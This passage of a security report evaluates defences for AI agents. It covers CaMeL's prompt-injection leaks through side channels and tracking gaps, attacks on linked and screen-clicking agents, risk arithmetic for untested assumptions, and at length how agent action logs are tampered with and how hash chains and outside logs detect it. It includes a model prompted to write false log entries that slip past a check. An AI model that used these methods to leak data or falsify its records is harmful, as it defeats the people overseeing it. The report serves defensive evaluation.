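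CaMeL's designers themselves demonstrated two leaks through side channels, which reveal information without an openly forbidden action. In one, the program requests an outside web page only if a private value meets some condition, so the page's owner learns about the value from whether the request arrives. In the other, an error that depends on a private value stops the program before an action that an outsider can see. The designers also discussed a third channel, which uses a clock. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL has a strict mode that addresses the first two examples, and CaMeL programs cannot call the clock.

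Later work found gaps in the tracking itself. The example that Garby and colleagues give, based on one from the 1970s, works roughly like this:

1. Set A and B to true.
2. If the customer's balance is above $10,000, set A to false.
3. If A is still true, set B to false.
4. If B is true, send an email.

If the customer's balance is above $10,000, A becomes false, so the program leaves B unchanged and sends the email. Otherwise, B becomes false and no email goes out. The email therefore reveals whether the balance is above $10,000. CaMeL should block this email, but it marks a variable as secret only when the program changes that variable in a branch that runs. When the balance is above $10,000, the program skips the branch that changes B, so B stays unmarked.

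CaMeL also reruns failed programs in a loop that its tracking doesn't cover. Whether a policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so each rerun may reveal another bit of the secret. Twenty bits can identify any whole-dollar balance up to about $1 million.

Both leaks require a program of a suitable form. An outsider who controls only documents doesn't normally write CaMeL's programs, but there are exceptions. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policy checks, a user asked it to follow a file's instructions precisely. In two runs, the planning model wrote a program that would carry out whatever tool calls the file named, which gave the attacker control of the agent. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the completed runs but finished only 37.5% of ordinary banking tasks, about half as many as without them. A report on CaMeL therefore needs to specify whether the policy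 checks were on.

Other researchers applied the design to settings that the original claim did not cover. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several CaMeL agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. A user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, but the applicant database contained a malicious instruction. One agent copied the summary into its request to another agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the data to an outsider. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own. The rate fell to zero when the agents kept instructions separate from untrusted data as they passed both to each other.

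In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that click on a screen. The agent's plan has to cover many possible screens, so an attacker can steer the agent into a harmful branch already in it, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. In tests by Zingrillo and colleagues, this attack, which Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call branch steering, succeeded 89.5% of the time against a basic two-model agent. But that agent had none of CaMeL's data policies, which are hard to apply to clicks because the same click can open a tab or confirm a bank transfer.

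The results on connected agents and on clicking agents are not breaks of CaMeL under Carlini and colleagues' rule. The gap in the tracking is closer to a break, because CaMeL's designers meant the tracking to stop leaks of this kind, though they had already stated that CaMeL was vulnerable to side channels. A company that plans to connect several agents should care more about the 0.2% than about which of these results counts as a break.

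### The arithmetic of an exclusion

Suppose the company's test suggests a 2% chance that a thief steals money within a year, as long as nobody changes the payment tool's description without approval. If someone does change it, the chance is 90%. The company thinks there is a 5% chance that this happens. Write q for the chance that the assumption fails, and $h_0$ and $h_1$ for the chances of harm when it holds and when it fails. The total risk is

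$$R=(1-q)h_0+q\,h_1=0.95\times0.02+0.05\times0.90=0.019+0.045=0.064$$

The total is 6.4%, more than three times the tested figure, and about 70% of it comes from the part that nobody tested. The two parts are equal when $(1-q)h_0=q\,h_1$, which gives

$$q=\frac{h_0}{h_0+h_1}=\frac{0.02}{0.92}\approx 2.2\%$$

| Chance that the assumption fails | Tested part | Untested part | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
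| 1% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 1.6% | 18.0% | 19.6% |

This affects where the company should spend its money. A better filter that halves the tested risk to 1% would lower the total from 6.4% to about 5.5%, while halving the chance that the assumption fails would lower it to 4.2%. Comparing the description with an approved copy would therefore probably do more good than improving the filter, though most evaluators would find the filter more interesting to work on.

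Exclusions that are reasonable individually can also add up until a good test result is nearly meaningless. If a claim depends on ten independent assumptions, each with a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If any failure raises the chance of harm to 90%, the total risk is about 37%.

The value of q is usually a guess, and it may change, because thieves who keep failing with false bills have a reason to try another method. It's better to report the total for a range of values, as the table does, than to rely on a single estimate.

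The other two numbers can sometimes come from experiments. COBRA can use a list of the operations a website allows. In tests by Zingrillo and colleagues on WASP, none of the 19 attacks within its scope succeeded when it had such lists, but 14 succeeded when it could only restrict which sites the agent contacted. If half of the attacks took place on sites without a list, the expected success rate would be about 37%. Website owners may not publish these lists, so a buyer should ask how many of the sites their agent uses have one.

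### Deciding what to test next

The company can't test everything it left out, so it needs an order. Four things matter: how likely an attacker is to use the ability, how much harm would follow, how likely a test is to reverse the conclusion, and what the test would cost. A rough score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{likelihood}\times\text{harm}\times\text{chance of reversal}}{\text{cost of the test}}$$

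If a bad result would lead to a complete fix, the top line is the loss that the test can be expected to prevent. The numbers below are invented, and likelihood means the chance that someone tries the attack within a year:

| Exclusion | Likelihood | Harm | Chance of reversal | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the payee's name | 10% | $5,000 | 30% | $100 | 1.5 |
| One text spread over several bills | 10% | $25,000 | 20% | $400 | 1.25 |
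| Rewritten tool description | 5% | $25,000 | 50% | $1,000 | 0.6 |
| Poisoned training data | 0.1% | $25,000 | 10% | $50,000 | Under 0.001 |

The payee's name ranks first because its test is so cheap, even though the possible loss is the smallest. A rewritten description has the largest expected loss, $625 a year, but its score is below 1, which means the test costs more than it can be expected to save in one year. The test would pay for itself in the second year if the threat stayed the same.

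Evaluators can easily forget to consider how likely a test result is to reverse a decision. If the company has already decided that an accountant will approve every payment, a test may find a serious weakness without changing any decision. The money would be better spent on a test whose result could stop the launch.

The company should vary its guesses before relying on the order. Doubling the likelihood of a rewritten description raises its score to 1.25, the same as the text spread over several bills. Training-data poisoning stays last even if its likelihood is a hundred times higher. A score in dollars doesn't work well for harm that nobody can repair, so abilities that could cause such harm should go at the top of the list.

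### A scope statement

Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend that reports on AI system tests describe the attacker's abilities, the behaviour they caused, how often the attack succeeded or under what conditions, which of the system's purposes it defeated, the consequences, and a remedy. The scope statement should also list what the test left out and the assumptions the result depends on. Modest wording also helps, as when *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* explains, after its small test of Progent, that "the defense held" means only that it "held against this test".

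For the bill-paying agent, with invented results, the statement might read:

> In November 2026, the company tested its bill-paying agent on 100 cases. The attacker could send bills as a stranger or from a real supplier's mailbox, knew the agent's prompt and filter, and could rehearse 20,000 times on a copy of the agent. An attacker like this has about a 9% chance of stealing money within 15 attempts (95% confidence interval: 4% to 16%) and can take at most $25,000 before the Friday check, provided that the payment tool's description matches the approved copy, the $5,000 daily limit works and the accountant checks the bank statement every Friday. The test did not cover instructions in payees' names or text spread over several bills, because the company has not built those tests yet. It also did not cover changes to the supplier list, which the company tests separately, or attackers who can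 alter the action log. The result does not apply to misleading summaries. The engineers compare the tool's description with the approved copy before each run, the finance team tests the daily limit every month, and the head of accounts confirms each Friday check. The company will repeat the test if it changes the model, prompt, filter or tools.

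## Log tampering as a worked case

The detector checks the bill-paying agent's action log every evening for suspicious payments, and an evaluator may later use the same log to count how many attacks the detector caught. A thief who removes entries can therefore hide a payment from the detector and also keep the evaluator from seeing that the detector missed it.

Suppose the agent makes 100 malicious payments and the thief deletes the log entries for 20 of them. The detector raises an alert for 72 of the other 80. An evaluator who scores from the log would report a 90% detection rate, but the true rate is 72%. If the thief deleted all 100 entries, the evaluator would find no failures because the log would contain no attacks.

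An evaluator can avoid the scoring error by using a record the attacker can't reach, though this doesn't help the detector, which still has only the log. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, attacked four agents and judged the results with a monitor in the operating system's kernel, partly because an agent's later actions might undo the effects of an attack.

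### How common the exclusion is

Intrusion detectors are programs that look for signs of an attacker in a computer's records. For *SoK* (October 2026), Heinzl and Nissl read 160 papers on intrusion detection in full and checked what they assume about their evidence. The question of whether the records can be trusted applied to 38 papers on recent detectors, most of which trace how processes, files and network connections affect one another. In 28 of the 38, the designers trust the logs or the system that captures them, or put tampering out of scope. None of the 38 specifies which of its conclusions would still hold if someone deleted, delayed or forged records.

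The other ten papers are probably no more cautious. Heinzl and Nissl found strong trust assumptions wherever the papers described what an attacker could do to the evidence, so these ten seem not to discuss it. The sample favours highly cited papers and systems that the reviewers considered important, so the figure of 28 out of 38 is more representative of influential work than of the whole field.

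*KAIROS* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2024) uses typical wording: "we assume the integrity of the output data" from the system that records events. *METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) similarly assumes that "attackers cannot directly modify the contents of audit logs". To justify the assumption, both papers point to tamper-evident logging, which makes later changes to a record detectable. *METANOIA* calls it "beyond the scope of this paper".

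It makes sense to study detection in accurate records first, because a detector that fails there is useless whether or not anyone tampers with the logs. But a buyer needs both detection and log protection to work, and Heinzl and Nissl found that none of the detectors uses the guarantees of tamper-evident logging when analysing records.

Cheng and colleagues' main example also depends heavily on the assumption. In that simulated intrusion, the attacker gains root privileges and stores a malicious file in the directory where Linux usually keeps its logs. Root privileges normally give an attacker full control of a machine, including the ability to change any logs on it. The assumption might still hold if the records leave the machine immediately or if something the attacker can't control protects them, but then the detector's results depend on that protection.

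### What happens to real records

*It takes two* (Shier, Gunn and Wood, 2025) covers 413 attacks that the security company Sophos handled in 2024. Logs were missing in 47% of cases. Investigators simply couldn't get them in 20%, attackers had cleared them in 17%, and the victim hadn't kept them long enough in 7%. These three figures add up to 44%, close to the 47% total, so they appear to be percentages of all cases. That would mean attackers cleared logs in about 70 cases.

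An earlier Sophos report found more tampering. According to IT-Online, it covered cases from January 2022 to mid-2023 and found logs missing in nearly 42%. In 82% of those, or about 34% of all cases, attackers had disabled logging or wiped the logs. The difference between the reports doesn't show that tampering became rarer, because the earlier figure includes disabled logging and comes from customers who called for help after an attack. The 2024 data also include customers whom Sophos was already monitoring, and logs were missing in 39% of those customers' cases, compared with 66% of the other cases.

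The most recent report, Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), covers 661 cases up to October 2025 but gives no figure for attackers clearing logs. Cases of logs lost to short retention periods doubled, largely because some firewalls keep records for only seven days, or even 24 hours.

Most of these victims were companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, and the reports concern ordinary break-ins, not attacks on AI agents. Still, if attackers clear logs in about one case in six, an evaluator can't dismiss this ability as rare. The true share of tampering may be higher, because investigators are less likely to notice one altered entry than an empty log. In the 2024 figures, more logs were missing for mundane reasons than because of attackers, so a detector has to handle gaps that no attacker caused.

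Agents often make tampering easier. Pirch and colleagues report that most agents keep a simple log file, which malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite. They tested whether someone who could only send an agent messages could tamper with its log. The attack worked on three of the four agents, including IronClaw, whose designers made security a main goal. They mostly used the recommended default settings and allowed up to three tries per attack. This matches the case in which the bill-paying agent has a general file tool that lets an outsider change the log without an administrator's account.

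### Four levels of protection

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, grade the protection of an agent's records on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Level | Protection | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change entries without leaving a trace |
| 1 | Append-only | The storage system refuses to delete or reorder entries |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the mathematical link to later ones |
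| 3 | Signed | An outsider can check a digital signature without relying on the original system |

Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Speed probably doesn't explain why so few had it, because their own system, which checks each action before it runs and keeps tamper-evident records, added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

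The scale is useful for comparing products, but a higher level doesn't guarantee better evidence. For example, if a program signs each entry separately, someone could remove the last ten entries and leave the remaining signatures valid. The scale also doesn't cover whether the entries were true when the program wrote them.

### A hash chain with an outside anchor

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and even a small change to the text gives a different value. In a hash chain, each entry's value also depends on the value before it:

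$$h_i=H(e_i\,\|\,h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is entry number i, H is the hash function, and ∥ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value $h_0$, and its latest value depends on every entry so far. An outside anchor is a copy of that latest value and the number of entries, held by someone who doesn't control the log.

A toy function makes this easy to follow. Multiply the previous value by 7, add the amount of the payment in dollars, and keep only the last three digits. If the chain starts at 0 and the agent makes three payments, the values are as follows:

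1. The agent pays $120. The sum is 7 × 0 + 120 = 120, so the first value is 120.
2. The agent pays $4,800. The sum is 7 × 120 + 4,800 = 5,640, so the second value is 640.
3. The agent pays $310. The sum is 7 × 640 + 310 = 4,790, so the third value is 790.

The program then sends "790, three entries" to the company's outside auditor. Suppose someone later changes the second payment to $480. The correct values for the changed log would be 320 for the second entry and 550 for the third. The table shows what an auditor would find in this and other cases:

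| State of the log | Check of the log alone | Check against the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Passes | Passes |
| Entry 2 changed, old values kept | Fails, because entry 2 should have the value 320, not 640 | Fails |
| Entry 2 changed, all values updated to match | Passes | Fails, because the last value is 550, not 790 |
| Entry 3 removed | Passes | Fails, because there are two entries, not three |

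Without the anchor, the auditor would miss the last two cases. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safety layer for AI agents that design genomes, acknowledges this limit. In its current release, the same administrator controls the log and the program that checks it. The chain can reveal accidental damage, or tampering by people without special privileges, but not a rewrite by someone who controls both the log and the program. If the hash function also uses a secret key, the check can detect changes by someone who can write to the log but doesn't have the key.

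The toy function is too weak for real use. A payment of $5,800 would give the same second value as one of $4,800, so the chain would not reveal that change. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a more elaborate version for AI agents. Their program groups entries into batches and combines the hashes of each batch in pairs until one value, $M_t$, remains. It then links the batches:

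$$R_t=H(M_t\,\|\,R_{t-1})$$

The program publishes only $R_t$ and a pointer to the previous batch, on a public blockchain that no single party to a dispute controls. To check one entry in a batch of 100, an auditor needs about seven other hashes from that batch instead of all the entries. The auditor recomputes $M_t$ and $R_t$, compares $R_t$ with the published value, and checks that no batch is missing from the sequence. In tests on simulated agent activity, this method detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry, and every attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms.

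Publishing in batches of 100 entries cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries, or about 0.23 cents per batch. At that price, a company that pays 50 bills a day could publish an anchor after every payment for about 12 cents a day. The company may not need a blockchain, since Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough for internal audits.

Frequent anchors matter because each one protects only the entries made before it. If the program sends an anchor every hour and someone takes control of the server at 10:50, they could change the entries made since 10:00 without causing any check to fail. An anchor also can't restore what a changed entry originally said, so the company needs a copy of the log somewhere else. The check helps the detector only if someone runs it before the detector reads the log.

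Cheng and colleagues' reply therefore holds for records that someone alters or deletes after an anchor has covered them. But it applies only if the company has an anchor, and citing the technique doesn't show that any particular deployment has one.

### What a valid chain cannot show

Suppose the agent makes four payments but the program records only three. The chain over those three entries is valid and matches its anchor. The log, chain and anchor would be the same if the agent had made only three payments, so no check that uses only these can tell the two situations apart. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) calls this the difference between integrity and completeness, and proves, under a formal model, that evidence cannot support a claim about all of an agent's actions without an independent record that covers them.

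False entries cause the same problem. If an attacker controls the program that writes the log, it can record a payment to a thief as a payment to an approved supplier, then add the entry to the chain in the normal way. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they don't try to guarantee that every event reaches their recorder, and can't guarantee that new entries are true once an attacker fully controls the machine.

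Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on a real agent in *Hearsay*. They studied the harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools and usually writes the log. They added a hash chain to the log kept by the harness of aider, a coding agent, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs and so revealed none of the changes, while a separate log kept outside the harness revealed all of them.

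The hash chain scored zero because it can only detect changes made after a record is added, and these records were already false when the harness added them. The 28 runs show that harnesses can write false records, but not how often they do. The outside log's perfect score is also less impressive because the researchers knew what was false in these runs, which they call their easiest test.

Their outside log records the traffic between the harness and the model, as well as the processes that the harness starts and the files it changes. The harness can't avoid either of these recording points. The researchers then compare this log with the harness's record. An entry that appears only in the outside log was omitted from the harness's record, and an entry that appears only in the harness's record was added or changed.

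Harder tests gave slightly worse results:

| Test | Changes found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False records written by aider | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| New records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 after adding exemptions |
| New model, with all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The last row is the best evidence, because the researchers couldn't adjust the rules after seeing the records. The zero in that row is for the check for additions and changes. The check for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 records, but those records had real gaps. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the unmodified SWE-agent harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. Replies rejected for this or one other reason were missing from the records of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs, even though there was no attacker.

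Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to add statements that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but the model succeeded in the 35 attempts where it repeated a genuine sentence from the record. Repetition stopped working after the researchers changed a line of code to count each sentence only once.

An outside log works only if the harness can't write to it or reach the model by another route, and if the people who run the log are honest. To test the last assumption, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all matched the outside log exactly.

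Asking a language model to look for signs of tampering is a much weaker protection. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and showed models and people either the original or the changed copy:

| Reader | Changed copies called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

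Gemini caught the most changes only by also flagging two in five of the originals. The changes were careful, so clumsy tampering might be easier to detect. Omissions were even harder to detect. When asked whether aider's records were faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 unaltered ones. The bill-paying company's detector is also a language model, so the company shouldn't expect it to detect a missing entry on its own.

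### Which researchers already know more than one of these results

Few researchers have studied detection and unreliable records together, but Heinzl and Nissl found some exceptions outside the 38 papers. One investigation system is designed for an operating system that is already compromised, and observes it from the layer below. Another's threat model includes an attacker with root privileges who tampers with a tracing program. Some tools that check logs against a policy give a verdict only when an incomplete log has enough information to support one.

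Zhao applies the same idea to agents, with three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. In an invented case, a firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. The mail gateway's log contains one such email that has no record on the approval server. If the server's log is complete for that period, this single email contradicts the claim. For another email, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour, so the verdict is undecidable.

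The company's detector should work this way too. If a day's log is missing or fails its check against the anchor, the detector should report the result as unknown, because "no alert" would wrongly suggest that nothing happened. An accountant should then look at the bank statement.

### A follow-up test for the bill-paying agent

The earlier rating put log tampering by outsiders in a separate tier, which the company still has to test. The test should measure how much detection the company loses when the log is wrong. It doesn't need to show how anyone would change the log, because testers can edit copies on a test system. The procedure has five steps:

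1. Simulate 100 working days and insert one malicious payment into each, whatever the model decides to do. Simulate another 100 days with only genuine payments.
2. Have the simulated bank keep its own list of payments, and score every result from that list.
3. Copy each log and change only the entry for the malicious payment.
4. Run the same detector on every version without telling it which version it has.
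5. Compare the results day by day.

The table gives the number of days, out of 100, on which the company gets an alert. The results are invented. Each of the last two columns combines the detector with one extra check.

| Version | Entry for the malicious payment | Detector alone | With an outside anchor | With a daily bank comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | True | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Altered | Changed later to show an approved supplier's account | 31 | 100 | 100 |
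| Deleted | Removed later | 6 | 100 | 100 |
| Missing | Never written | 6 | 6 | 100 |
| False from the start | Written with an approved supplier's account | 31 | 31 | 100 |

Suppose the detector also raises an alert on 6 of the 100 days without a malicious payment. Its 6 alerts on the deleted version then only match its false alarm rate, so it can no longer detect the theft.

The loss of detection for version v is

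$$L_v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(d_{i,\text{intact}}-d_{i,v}\right)$$

where n is the number of days, and d is 1 if there was an alert on day i and 0 otherwise. For the detector alone, the loss is 57 percentage points when the entry is altered and 82 when it is deleted. Using the same days in every version makes these differences more precise. If altering the entry removed 59 alerts and added 2, the 95% confidence interval for the loss would run from about 47 to 67 points.

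The detector sees the same text in the deleted and missing versions, so its results on the two should differ only by chance. A large difference would suggest a mistake in the test, such as a leftover gap in the entry numbers. Clumsy edits can also make a detector look better than it is. Dai and colleagues needed five rounds of repairs before a strong model could no longer pick out their altered records by comparing them with the originals.

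The anchor column shows the effect of tamper-evident logging, the usual reply. With these numbers, it fully solves the problem for entries that someone alters or deletes later, but does not help with entries that were missing or false from the start.

The bank comparison covers all four kinds of tampering because the bank, not the agent's software, writes the statement. If the accountant checked daily instead of every Friday, a thief who hid payments could take at most $5,000, down from $25,000. Tampering would then make the thief easier to catch than leaving the log alone, since the detector misses 12 of the 100 thefts when the log is intact.

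In a real comparison, the bank might list a payment a day late, which would look like a false entry in the log. The company should decide how to treat such cases before the test and count the false alarms on the 100 clean days. The accountant should also get the statement directly from the bank, because an administrator who can change the log might be able to change a copy on the same server. The statement doesn't include the reason the model gave for a payment, so the company would need another independent record to check that.

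Three additions would make the test more complete. The testers could delay an entry until after the evening check, since Heinzl and Nissl list delayed records alongside deleted ones. They could remove a whole day's log, as a server failure might. They could also combine tampering with the main attack to measure how it changes the thief's chance of stealing money before an alert. In the earlier example, where each bill gave the thief a 2% chance of stealing money, lowering the chance of an alert per bill from 10% to 1% would raise that chance from about 17% to about 67%.

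The company can add the result to its scope statement:

With a complete and accurate log, the detector raised an alert on 88 of 100 days with a malicious payment and on 6 of 100 days without one. When someone had altered the payment's entry, it raised an alert on 31 days. When the entry was absent, it raised alerts no more often than on days without a malicious payment. We scored all results from the bank's records. The outside anchor reveals entries that someone changes or removes after the anchor covers them, but only the comparison with the bank statement reveals entries that were false or missing from the start.
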